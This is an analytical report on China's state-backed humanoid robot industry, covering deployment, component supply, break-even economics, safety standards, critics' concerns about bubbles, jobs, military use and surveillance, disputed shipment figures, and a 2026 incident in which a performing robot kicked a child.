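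Deployment is growing too, and Wei expects output of more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. Some of this growth comes from state programmes rather than lower prices. A Chinese expert quoted by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) says the country's lead in making robots and its many suppliers of key parts have helped lower costs and speed up commercial use.

The step from deployment to data is the least certain. China has an unusual variety of factories for robots to learn in, but Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer found that developers often struggle to get the data, and that some industry leaders want the government to open datasets held by its agencies and state companies. Old records may not help much. Xie Yipeng, who runs industrial projects at Unitree, thinks physical AI has a strong chance of emerging in factories. But he says in Gasgoo's *Unitree's Xie Yipeng* (2026) that older data formats don't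 meet the requirements of AI training, and that the oldest industries with the highest standards have the heaviest burden.

A robot maker could avoid the problem by deploying its own machines. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says in Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026) that his firm could easily afford 10,000 robots for testing. At the list price of Unitree's cheapest humanoid, they would cost about 300 million yuan, roughly one and a half times this year's average investment deal in the sector. Wang also concedes that robot developers have been slower than developers of large AI models to automate the cycle of collecting data, labelling it and retraining. Until they automate it, the amount of useful data will probably grow more slowly than the number of robots.

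### Chips, screws and robot brains

Reliance on Nvidia is the most obvious weak point. Most leading Chinese humanoid makers use its Jetson computers inside their robots, its simulation software to train them, or both. American export controls have so far focused on data-centre chips, which Jetson modules can't replace, but Chang and colleagues warn that this may change as the modules become more powerful.

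SemiAnalysis, however, describes Unitree's G1 as free of American components. Both accounts could be right, because Unitree trains its robots in Nvidia's Isaac Lab, and a robot can depend on American software without containing American parts. But Unitree was also among the first companies to receive Nvidia's newest Jetson module, so it has not given up American hardware entirely. The training software may matter more to the industrial base argument, since a firm that lost it would have to rebuild its development process as well as replace a part.

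Precision screws are a narrower problem. Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90 percent of the ball screws used for precise positioning in robots. McKinsey is more worried about planetary roller screws, which carry heavier loads and have fewer suppliers and long delivery times. Chinese firms such as Hengli have started making them, and a bigger humanoid market would give those firms a reason to expand.

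Force sensors may already be less of a weakness for China. Cheung's 2025 *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* listed torque sensors among the parts that China had to buy abroad, and Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer said much the same about six-axis force sensors nine months later. But Chang and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that one Chinese maker, Link-Touch, had more than 70 percent of the market for six-axis sensors, though they didn't specify which market. Foreign robot makers also depend on China. Elon Musk has said that a shortage of magnets, which come mostly from China, affected production of Tesla's Optimus.

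In a Chinese ranking cited by Chang and colleagues, Japan gets an A for motors, reducers, screws and sensors, China and Europe get a B, and the United States gets a C. The United States gets the A for computing and data processing.

The gap in robot AI models is harder to close with factories. Google DeepMind introduced the vision-language-action model. Chang and colleagues found that Chinese teams had made progress on particular tasks but still lacked a strong general model. The Beijing firm Galbot, for example, used separate models for grasping, navigation and shop work.

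That was in April 2026. In November, Wang reported that two Unitree robots had fought each other without a human operator, using a single model that turned camera images directly into decisions. The robots chose from a dozen to about 20 actions, which is a real advance in autonomy but far from handling the unpredictable situations in a warehouse. In October, China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) reported his estimate that the breakthrough was one to two years away.

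### "Electric cars began the same way"

Supporters reply that China's electric cars once had similar weaknesses. Wang has said that robotics is where electric vehicles were ten years ago. Morgan Stanley likewise expects humanoids to repeat the growth of electric cars with the help of China's supply chain, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). The electric carmakers BYD and XPeng are also speeding up plans to mass-produce humanoids, the South China Morning Post reports.

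In Chang and colleagues' account, one leading Western firm, Tesla, faced many state-backed Chinese firms that learned to build cheap cars first and good ones later. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer add that competition between provinces wasted a great deal of money but still produced technical breakthroughs. On this view, a period of mediocre robots and crowded markets is a normal stage on the way to leadership.

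According to McKinsey, parts makers won't invest in large production lines until humanoids sell in volume, but customers won't buy many humanoids until parts become cheaper. Someone therefore has to place orders before they make commercial sense. Private factory owners usually can't do that, which is a reason for state support through state companies with robot quotas.

But even poor early electric cars could take their owners to work, and mass production then made a working product cheaper and better. Many humanoids can't yet do the jobs factories would buy them for, and ordering more motors won't give them that ability. The electric-car precedent is therefore fairly good evidence that Chinese firms will solve the problems with screws and prices. It's much weaker evidence about the AI that controls the robots, because progress there depends on deployment producing the necessary training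 data, which is uncertain.

### When a humanoid pays for itself

Guotai Securities' break-even price of 160,000 yuan assumes that one robot replaces one worker on one shift. A slightly longer formula shows what happens when it doesn't:

$$P = w \times T \times e \times s$$

Here $P$ is the highest price worth paying, $w$ is the worker's annual wage (80,000 yuan), $T$ is the number of years the factory allows to recover the price (two), $e$ is the robot's productivity compared with a worker's, and $s$ is the number of shifts the robot works each day. The last two columns show how long the factory would take to recover its money at the average prices in Chang and colleagues, 300,000 to 500,000 yuan.

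| Productivity | Shifts | Break-even price (yuan) | Years to recover 300,000 | Years to recover 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a worker | 1 | 160,000 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Half | 1 | 80,000 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Half | 2 | 160,000 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Half | 3 | 240,000 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Same as a worker | 2 | 320,000 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

A robot half as productive as a human worker can make up the difference by working a second shift, but that only brings the price a factory can justify back to 160,000 yuan, about half of what the cheapest robot in the range costs. To justify 300,000 yuan within two years, a robot would have to work two shifts at nearly human speed, or three at a little over 60 percent of it. Rising wages help, since each extra 1,000 yuan in annual wages adds 2,000 yuan to the price a factory can pay for a robot that fully replaces one worker.

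Long hours are at least plausible, because UBTech's Walker S2 can change its own batteries and doesn't have to stop to charge. But the formula leaves out electricity, repairs, installation and the wages of anyone who supervises the robot or operates it remotely. It also assumes that a robot with half a worker's output saves half a wage, which is true only if the factory can reorganise the work to need fewer people. The real break-even price is probably lower than the table shows.

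Prices are falling, though. In June 2026, Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 humanoid from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). China Daily's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) reports that prices are also plummeting in the commercial and industrial sectors. An R1 would pay for itself in two years by doing less than a fifth of one worker's job. If factories still don't buy it in large numbers to replace workers, the obstacle must be what it can do, not its price.

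The larger machines that might do a full job cost more to build. McKinsey puts the parts for a typical humanoid at $30,000 to $150,000. Even the low end, about 200,000 yuan, is above the break-even price before assembly costs and profit. The industry's long-term target for parts is less than $20,000, or about 135,000 yuan. A robot built from parts at that cost could sell for 160,000 yuan with a modest margin, which fits Guotai's threshold. The government's case depends on Chinese suppliers reaching that cost with a robot that can do a full worker's job, or half of that job for twice as long.

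### Standards that serve safety and scale

Officials present safety as part of the same programme. They argue that if China writes standards early and revises them as the industry grows, it can have both safer robots and more of them. The closest thing to an official statement of this argument is MIIT's August 2026 draft guideline on humanoid standards. According to Xinhua, the draft says fast growth has created an urgent need for common terms, interfaces and tests to guide innovation and large-scale use. It puts safety and ethics in the same system of standards as performance, and proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, starting with the most urgent needs and making "dynamic updates" later.

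Wei took the same position in October, promising both to expand commercial use and to strengthen monitoring of product quality, cybersecurity and data security. The science ministry's November ethics guidelines also pair the industry's "healthy development" with guarding against ethical risks, according to Xinhua.

The argument is convincing for some standards. If every maker used the same joint connector, a supplier could sell the same actuator to ten firms, make it more cheaply and test it more thoroughly. A common test of how a robot stops would help buyers compare products and identify dangerous ones. McKinsey, which has no stake in MIIT's programme, advises parts makers to invest in safety certification because it makes customers more willing to buy. Early rules can also save money, because designing a force limit into a new arm is cheaper than adding one to thousands of arms already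 in use.

The two aims conflict when a safety requirement makes the robot slower. Suppose a standard required a humanoid to move more slowly near people, and this cut its output by a fifth. By the formula above, the robot's value would fall from 160,000 yuan to 128,000, and the industry already struggles to reach the higher figure. Makers would have reason to ask for a looser limit, and the ministry could use the promised "dynamic updates" to loosen a standard as well as tighten it.

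## The critics' cases

Some of the most serious criticism of the push comes from inside China. Researchers at a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai argue that robots are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to make them safe, and the NDRC has warned of a bubble. Analysts abroad worry more about what happens if the push succeeds, because good, cheap Chinese robots could also serve China's military, carry sensors into foreign homes and factories, and perhaps bring the country closer to general AI.

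### Abilities ahead of safety

In *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Embodied AI*, a roadmap from Shanghai AI Laboratory, East China Normal University and Tsinghua University, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that robot products are improving quickly but often lack reliable safety mechanisms, while academic safety research is fragmented and lags behind. Lu Chaochao and Zhou Bowen, who worked on the roadmap, had also co-written *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which makes a similar argument about AI in general. The title refers to the 45-degree line on a graph where capability and safety rise at the same rate.

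The roadmap describes five levels of safety:

| Level | What keeps the robot safe | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| L1, alignment | Training to refuse harmful instructions and follow basic safety norms | People can trick the robot, and the training may fail in unfamiliar conditions |
| L2, intervention | The robot shows what it intends to do, and a person can stop or redirect it | Someone has to watch constantly |
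| L3, mimetic reflection | The robot imitates behaviour that people have already checked | The behaviour may not carry over to new tasks |
| L4, evolutionary reflection | The robot keeps looking for its own weaknesses and correcting them | Trials give evidence of safety but no guarantee in advance |
| L5, verifiable reflection | Engineers prove mathematically that the robot's behaviour stays within safe limits | The proofs need heavy computation, and the methods are immature |

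The weakness of L2 is also a business problem. Suppose one person on an ordinary factory wage watches $n$ robots. Each robot then has to earn back $1/n$ of a wage before it saves anything, so the break-even formula from the government's case becomes

$$P = w \times T \times s \times \left(e - \frac{1}{n}\right).$$

With a wage of 80,000 yuan a year, a two-year payback and one shift a day, a robot as productive as a worker is worth 120,000 yuan if four robots share a supervisor. A robot half as productive is worth 40,000 yuan, or nothing if only two robots share a supervisor. Factories therefore have a strong financial reason to remove the supervisor, possibly before anything from the higher levels is ready to take over.

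Chang and colleagues write that capability development is "vastly outpacing" safety research, but they cite only a February 2025 survey of vulnerabilities and attacks. Such a survey can show that robots have weaknesses, but not easily how fast the two fields are moving.

The reading list that Tan and colleagues published with their roadmap gives a rough idea of where the gaps are. It has 25 works on accurate perception but only two on controllability at the stage when a robot physically touches things. Those two are a 1959 paper on control theory and a 2009 work on linear systems, and neither deals with robots that learn. The compilers may have stopped looking before they found more. The list also counts Google's RT-2, the original vision-language-action model, as work on accuracy, so the line between capability research and safety research is blurry even for people who think one is far ahead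 of the other.

More recent surveys are still pessimistic. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) concludes that current systems "remain fragile" despite rapid progress in perception, planning and control. *From bits to atoms* (2026) traces how a fault in one layer of a robot can cause harm through another, and *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) adds that correct decisions and locally safe behaviour can still end in an unsafe result. In the cup handover, a camera fault might make the robot judge the seated woman's hand to be ten centimetres higher than it is. The planner would choose a sensible path to the wrong place, the controller would follow it smoothly, and the cup would hit her in the face. Testing the planner and the controller separately would not reveal the problem.

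*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) criticises task-completion rates for counting dangerous successes the same as safe ones. This criticism applies directly to the June 2026 deployment programme, whose sample form includes a target of 99 percent success at plugging in connectors. A robot could meet that target while regularly swinging its arm through the space where a person might stand.

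The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a risk. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action*, sort the risks into four kinds:

- Physical risks include deliberate attacks and accidents. One of their examples is a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it doesn't grasp that this is dangerous.
- Informational risks include robots that record the people around them or give them false answers.
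- Economic risks include lost jobs and the concentration of wealth and power among the owners of robots.
- Social risks include discrimination, emotional dependence and uncertainty about who is liable for harm.

An emergency stop or a force limit helps only with physical risks. Economic risks grow as robots improve, so fixing the technical faults would make those risks more pressing.

Perlo and colleagues examined American, EU and British rules but not Chinese ones. They found few reliable benchmarks, vague requirements for monitoring robots after sale, and no adequate way to certify robots that can move freely between homes, shops and public places. Safety oversight therefore lags outside China too, but China is trying to put more robots to work in the meantime.

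The government answers that it is writing safety rules as the industry grows, and that robots can start in standardised jobs at known sites. Starting that way is a reasonable approach to introducing a new machine. Robot safety is also an older field than the term "embodied AI" suggests, and Perlo and colleagues point to decades of work on mathematical tools for checking robot behaviour. Better capability can also improve safety, since a robot that sees people more accurately should be less likely to hit them. Safety was also among the 15 research priorities that came out of the 2025 China Embodied AI Conference, according to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer.

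The timing is harder to defend. Participants in the deployment programme had to report their results by 30 November 2026, and MIIT proposed its nine mandatory humanoid standards two days later. Earlier voluntary standards and ordinary workplace rules may have covered some of the risks, but the ministry set quotas before it had mandatory humanoid standards.

### More than 150 makers

On 27 November 2025 the NDRC's spokesperson, Li Chao, said that China had more than 150 humanoid robot companies and that the number was growing. More than half were start-ups or had come from other industries. She welcomed this as good for innovation, but warned that very similar products could crowd the market and leave less room for research and development. Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025) also reports her saying that the technology, business models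 and uses of humanoids were not yet mature.

Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) calls China's bubble warning a rare official expression of concern. Fortune's Chinese edition compares the industry to bike-sharing and semiconductors, where investment booms led to shake-outs that eliminated many smaller firms. According to eNCA's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk*, Goldman Sachs had recently made the more specific criticism that production was growing quickly without actual orders.

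Li's remarks don't seem to have frightened investors. Shares in UBTech rose more than 4 percent the next day, apparently because investors expected a large firm to gain from consolidation. In the following year, investment in embodied-AI companies roughly tripled. The state newspaper 经济参考报 still counted more than 140 humanoid makers in 2026, so there is little sign of a shake-out yet, although the two counts may use different definitions.

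Chang and colleagues describe an industry in which many firms are waging a price war and losing money on a product that is not fully ready for sale. They link this to "involution" (内卷), competition so intense that nobody makes a decent profit. Local governments can prolong this competition by supporting favored local firms. Beijing's city government, for example, has a 15-year, 100-billion-yuan fund for AI and robotics. But many local governments are deep in debt, and Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer doubt that all of them can keep paying.

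Thin margins could lead makers to spend less on safety. Some safety costs, such as a second brake or better force sensors, recur with every robot. An extra 3,000 yuan of parts would be 1 percent of the price of a 300,000-yuan factory humanoid, but 10 percent of the price of Unitree's cheapest model. Buyers can compare prices and watch a robot walk, but they can't easily see whether it would stop properly after a sensor fails. A maker that leaves out the extra parts can therefore undercut a more careful rival without its robot looking any worse to buyers.

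Other costs, such as a testing programme, are mostly fixed. China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, an average of about 85 for each of 150 firms. If a thorough programme cost 5 million yuan, the average firm would have to add almost 59,000 yuan to the price of each robot, while a firm that sold 10,000 robots would add 500 yuan. Output is actually spread very unevenly, so a typical small maker sells fewer than 85. On these assumptions, too many makers is a bigger problem for safety than low prices.

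Nobody appears to have shown that price competition leads robot makers to neglect safety. Chang and colleagues report both the price war and the lag in safety research, but they don't claim that one causes the other. Li's remark about research and development comes closest, because safety engineering is part of that budget, but she didn't mention safety. Showing a link would take something like data on makers' safety spending before and after price cuts, or failure rates for robots at different prices. Competition could also have the opposite effect. A maker that hopes to sell to hospitals or large factories may spend more on safety to stand out from 150 similar competitors, and a young firm could lose its investors after a serious accident.

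The NDRC wants to guide the boom rather than end it. 郑 (2025) reports in *国家发展改革委：建立健全具身智能行业准入和退出机制*, an article for the news site 环球网, that the commission plans industry standards, rules for entering and leaving the market, research on common technical problems and more shared testing facilities. Entry rules could keep out firms that can't afford proper testing.

But a shake-out would create its own safety problem. If a maker goes bankrupt, its robots may stay in use with nobody left to fix a software flaw or pay for a recall. The exit rules could require makers to set money aside or name a successor, but the NDRC's announcement doesn't include such details.

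### Jobs

Of the critics' economic concerns, ordinary people are most likely to share the fear of unemployment. Chang and colleagues report growing public anxiety amid estimates that robots could replace at least 70 percent of China's manufacturing jobs. That figure is second-hand, and their note for it lists two newspaper articles, a survey of public attitudes to generative AI and a 2017 study of which occupations computers might take over. It is also not a forecast, because it covers jobs that robots could replace and gives no date.

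Their more convincing argument is about who would bear the losses. China has nearly 300 million migrant workers, who typically have insecure jobs and no social safety net. Chang and colleagues cite several studies concluding that AI will destroy Chinese jobs much faster than it creates them. They put the shortage of AI specialists at 5 million, but those openings don't help a 50-year-old assembly worker much.

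Humanoids are a small part of this for now. MIIT expects output to exceed 100,000 this year. If 100,000 humanoids each worked one factory shift a day at half of human productivity, they would do the work of 50,000 people, or about one for every 6,000 migrant workers. The two million ordinary industrial robots already in Chinese factories matter far more.

The fear of a bubble also conflicts with the fear of mass unemployment, because robots that nobody can use profitably won't replace many workers. Both could still happen in sequence, if a crash leaves behind a few firms whose robots work well. But a critic who expects both should say which comes first, since a bubble calls for restraint in investment and mass unemployment calls for unemployment insurance.

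Officials prefer to talk about "empowerment" rather than "substitution", the terms used in an August 2025 document on the NDRC's website. Their stronger reply is that China has a labour shortage, and no one loses work if robots take jobs that employers can't fill. The government does not dismiss the risk entirely, and both the new five-year plan and the AI+ initiative call for assessments of AI's effect on employment. But Chang and colleagues see no intention of building a welfare state, so it's unclear what the government would do if an assessment found that AI was harming employment.

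### Military use

The strategic objection is that these robots have military uses, since a robot that can carry boxes over rough ground can also carry ammunition. Chinese planners have never kept civilian and military uses entirely separate. Cheung notes that Made in China 2025 already included special-purpose robots for hazardous or military work. PLA Daily uses the term "commander-fighters" for robots that would make their own tactical decisions. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer think such systems could affect the balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, especially if China exported them to countries such as Russia.

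University research gives a rough measure of the overlap. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the twelve Chinese institutions with the most papers on embodied AI since 2022. Two of them, Beihang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, belong to the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with ties to the Chinese military. They account for 29 of the 199 papers credited to the twelve. This shows a real connection, but not how much of the work had a military purpose.

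Many robot firms try to distance themselves from military work. Chang and colleagues expect this to become harder under "military-civil fusion", the national strategy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The evidence doesn't support the charge that the civilian programme is a cover for a military one, and a defender of the push could fairly add that nearly every advanced economy has dual-use robots and that an essay in an army newspaper is not an order for weapons. But critics can still make the milder claim that cheaper motors, better balance and more capable robot models will help the army whatever their makers intend.

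### Data and remote access

A robot in a home or factory also collects information. Perlo and colleagues warn that someone in a government or company who gained access to its data could follow people around the clock. Unlike a fixed security camera, a robot can move from room to room as it works. Hannas and colleagues describe a Chinese humanoid for malls and offices, Xialan S02, that recognises faces and can store a person's age and where it last saw them. In China, such robots could fill gaps in the state's surveillance system, which Chang and colleagues think would fit the leadership's vision.

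Other countries worry about dependence as well as spying. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer argue that reliance on Chinese robots could one day exceed the world's earlier reliance on China for 5G networks or solar panels, because robots can do so many kinds of work. A manufacturer that can repair a million foreign robots at once with a software update could in principle disable them the same way. Researchers have already found security flaws in robots on the market, and some foreign governments have begun to restrict Chinese models.

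China presents the same exports as a benefit to the buyers. In 2025 it announced an international AI cooperation initiative and a new World AI Cooperation Organization, partly to share practical applications with other countries. The risks critics raise also apply to any connected robot with cameras, wherever it was made, and an owner can reduce them by keeping the data on site and controlling updates. The objection specific to China is that Beijing could order a maker to use whatever access it has to its robots. Inspecting a robot can show whether that access exists, but not what a government would do with it.

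### A route to general AI

Hannas and colleagues make the most ambitious claim, that China sees embodiment as a critical path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Their evidence is mainly policy documents and statements by leading scientists. In May 2023 Beijing's city government listed embodied intelligence among the "new paths" in its measures for general AI. In October 2024 China's National Library of Standards issued a guide that grades embodied intelligence in stages, the last of which is AGI. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has called embodied intelligence the only way for AI to develop sustainably.

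The argument mostly follows Zhang Bo's reasoning that machines must also learn by acting in the physical world. A robot that puts a glass on a sloping table can observe directly whether it slides, while a language model has only descriptions. Many networked robots could share what each one learns, which would give them a supply of experience that no collection of text can match.

That supply is still slow and expensive to produce, with instructors repeating one grasp a thousand times. Language models have also become much better at reasoning without bodies, which weakens the claim that a body is necessary. Several of the scientists Hannas and colleagues quote head institutes that would benefit from more funding, so their enthusiasm is unsurprising. The publication record is also modest. Tsinghua, the leading institution, had 43 papers in almost four years.

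The CSET study says that China is investing in several routes to AGI, that embodiment won't automatically lead there, and that it's hard to tell how much of the research will produce general AI rather than more useful robots. The study establishes fairly well that influential people in China believe in the embodied route to AGI, but that doesn't mean the route works.

If it does work, ordinary product standards will be a poor fit, because limiting the force of a robot's arm doesn't address the risks from a machine that can plan and act as well as a person. Zhang Yaqin, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, expects AI risks to grow greatly as systems connect to robots, power grids and military infrastructure. But regulators can't wait for the argument about AGI to end before setting rules for the robots now on sale.

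### The facts in dispute

The government and its critics want different things to some extent, but much of their disagreement is about facts that someone could check:

- Does a robot that passes a test at its workplace stay safe when the floor is wet or a stranger walks in? The deployment programme assumes that results carry over to similar sites. Accident and near-miss records from those sites would help to settle this.
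- Do makers under price pressure spend less on safety? The critics have a plausible mechanism, and neither side has the figures.
- Do the robots fill vacancies or take jobs from people who want them? Employment records from the same factories before and after the robots arrived would say more than any national forecast.
- Who can reach a robot after its sale, and what data leaves it? Independent engineers can test this on individual models.
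- Does experience from robots make AI models better at anything besides controlling robots? The CSET argument depends on it, as do some of the hopes for the push within China.
- Will officials delay a deployment, or pull a product from the market, when safety requires it? The government's promise to develop safety and industry together depends most heavily on this one, and the best evidence would be a case in which they did so at the cost of missing a target.

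## Robots at work and what has gone wrong

Most of the humanoid robots shipped in 2026 are used for public performances, collecting training data or research. Fewer than one in five went to a factory or warehouse. The known injuries come mainly from public shows and contests, where the people nearby, some of them children, have no training in how to behave around a robot.

### Made, shipped, sold and used

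Estimates for 2025 range from about 13,000 to more than 18,000 humanoid robots. For China, Chang and colleagues put production at about 12,800, while 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites about 14,400 shipped. Worldwide, Fortune (2026) cites the research firm Omdia's figure of more than 13,000, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts 16,000, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) counts more than 18,000.

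The estimates for the first half of 2026 are much further apart. 廖 quotes the highest, from the head of a national industry group. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports an industry alliance's count, and Counterpoint Research (2026) published its own estimate. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports IDC's estimate, and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports one from Smart Analytics Global, another research firm.

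| Who counted | What they counted | Shipments, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National humanoid industry group | China | Over 40,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | Over 30,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | Over 22,000 |
| IDC | China | Over 19,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | World | About 19,100 |

The two industry bodies count more robots in China than the research firms count worldwide. 廖 warns against comparing the figure of 40,000 with the 2025 figure of 14,400, because neither report explains how it counted shipments. The research firms also differ somewhat. Counterpoint counts 9,700 robots from AgiBot, the largest maker, in the half-year, while Smart Analytics Global counts 8,400.

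The most recent figures support the lower counts. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimate that makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter. That nine-month world total is below the industry group's half-year total for China alone.

These counts are hard to reconcile with MIIT's forecast that China will make more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. People's Daily Online's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026) reports that an MIIT official, Gan Xiaobin, had already given that forecast in July. If output in the first three quarters matched Counterpoint's shipment figures, factories would have to make about 62,000 robots in the last quarter to reach 100,000, almost four times as many as in the third. In August, Counterpoint forecast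 just over 50,000 for the year. The ministry may be using a broader definition, or counting robots that their makers keep.

AgiBot's forecast looks doubtful for a similar reason. China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that the firm expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 units in 2026. But Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that it had made only 20,000 humanoids in total by September. More than 5,000 of those had shipped in 2025. Unless the forecast includes other kinds of robot, AgiBot needs to ship at least 25,000 more in three months to meet it.

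Not every robot that is built is also sold. Unitree's listing prospectus, which 廖 summarises, shows that the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked 5,215 as sold. Some buyers had not formally accepted their robots by the end of the year. This firm's gap between production and sales is only 9 percent, too small to explain why the national counts differ by a factor of two. Production capacity is a much less reliable guide to sales. UBTech could make more than 6,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2025, but it sold 1,079 full-size ones that year.

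Robots that makers use themselves also cause confusion. Morgan Stanley's long-term forecast excludes prototypes, trials before an order and internal use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. A robot that gathers data at its maker's own training site would count as output but not appear in that forecast.

Nobody publishes how many robots work near people on an ordinary day, which is the number that matters most for safety. Counterpoint's figures for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 54,000 robots worldwide, mostly from Chinese makers, but some of these will be broken, in storage or waiting for a task.

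### Where the robots go

Counterpoint's breakdown by use covers worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global attributes more than 85 percent of demand to Chinese customers, so the breakdown for China is probably similar. The unit numbers below are Counterpoint's shares multiplied by its total of 22,000 units.

| Setting | Share | Approximate units | People nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
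| Shows, data collection and research | Over 60% | Over 13,000 | Audiences at shows, trained staff elsewhere |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 | Shoppers, visitors and passengers |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 | Factory workers |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 | Warehouse workers |
| Anything else | At most 3% | Under 700 | Varies |

Unfortunately, the first row combines shows with laboratories, even though their robots come near very different groups of people. A research robot may be kept behind a locked door with two engineers, while a rented one can perform in a different shopping centre every weekend. Counting robots understates how much of the public's exposure comes from shows. If a rented robot gave 100 shows a year to 200 people each, 20,000 spectators would come near it, while a factory robot might work beside the same five people all year.

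Rental makes this exposure grow faster. Counterpoint says AgiBot's small X2 is widely used in China as a rented performer, and IDC found that users' acceptance of leasing and subscription had doubled in a year. An event company can now use a robot without buying one or employing anyone who knows it well. DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and public places accounted for most of the growth in shipments by the third quarter.

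Care is one of the government's main arguments for the push, but it hardly appears in these figures. Counterpoint doesn't list it separately, though some care robots may be included under "service". UBTech has started a home brand, UWORLD, which focuses on companionship, education and entertainment. Lifting a frail person out of bed is much harder, and a failure would do far more damage.

### How well they work

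Some newer results for single tasks are better than the 50% of human efficiency that UBTech's founder reported. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), a July Xinhua report on People's Daily Online, gives several such results, all from the companies themselves.

Aitu, a sewing-technology firm in Zhejiang, is testing robots that separate pieces of fabric and lay them out for a sewing machine. With one type of fabric and one product, they succeed 97 percent of the time, and more than 98 percent of the resulting sewing passes inspection, so about 95 of every 100 attempts produce an acceptable piece. Aitu estimates that a robot would pay for itself in 18 months. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots still can't run a whole production flow without people.

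On a seat-belt line, a robot called the G2 cut the time for tapping a hole from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. At that best speed, it would produce 40 percent more than the worker it replaced. This is consistent with the UBTech figure, since a robot should do best at a station built around one repeated movement. A factory could often use a conventional robot arm at such a station instead.

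The most impressive result is a G2 trial at an electronics manufacturer, in which the robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. But even a perfect shift leaves some uncertainty. If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate $p$ could still, with 95 percent confidence, be as high as about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{2283} \approx 0.13\%.$$

At that rate, the robot would make about three errors in every such shift. The calculation also assumes that later shifts resemble the first. According to the same Xinhua report, reflections and dust can disturb a robot's perception, and a robot trained on one material may struggle with another.

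China Daily reports that in a longer test, eight AgiBot robots worked around the clock from 23 to 28 June on a tablet production line in Nanchang, where they loaded and moved parts accurately to within one millimetre. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies took one or two weeks. Copying workstations this quickly helps the firm expand, but it would also copy any undetected fault in the first one.

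None of these figures measures safety. To judge safety, a buyer would need to know how often people came within the robot's reach, how often it stopped in time and how often staff had to step in.

### Who is in control

There is no national count of how many working robots are autonomous. The best figure comes from Beijing's 2026 humanoid half-marathon, where IDC reports that 38 percent of the more than 100 teams, including the winner, used fully autonomous navigation. The other teams, more than 60 of them, relied on people for at least some of the navigation. The scoring rules rewarded autonomy, which gave teams an incentive that a theme park doesn't have.

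Xinhua describes walking, visual navigation and route planning as maturing, and grasping and assembly as harder. In factories, robots increasingly choose their own movements within one narrow task, while nearby staff handle everything else. At training sites, people often steer the robots directly.

Robots in shows mostly follow programmed routines or remote operators' commands. Whoever wrote a routine can predict the robot's movements, but the robot may not detect a spectator, and a scripted kick follows the same path even if a child is standing there.

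### The record of harm

The best-known injury happened at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-west China, and reached the international press in early June 2026. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), an article in South Korea's Asia Business Daily, gives the fullest account. A humanoid robot was performing martial arts for a large crowd when a kindergarten-age boy leaned in close. The robot's foot hit him in the abdomen during a spinning kick, and he crouched down in pain. He was reportedly not seriously hurt. Chinese media identified the robot as a Unitree G1.

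Accounts of the cause differ. Lim points to such robots' limited ability to recognise and avoid sudden changes around them. Prada (2026) reports in Vice's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". The boy's parents said that staff were controlling the robot and offered no help afterwards, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español.

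All three explanations could be true at once. A staff member could have started a programmed kick, and the robot could have performed it as designed, with no sensor checking whether anyone was in the way. In that case the most obvious failure was letting a crowd stand within reach of the robot's leg. A rope and two metres of empty floor would have prevented the injury without any improvement in AI. Lim mentions no official investigation, recall or penalty.

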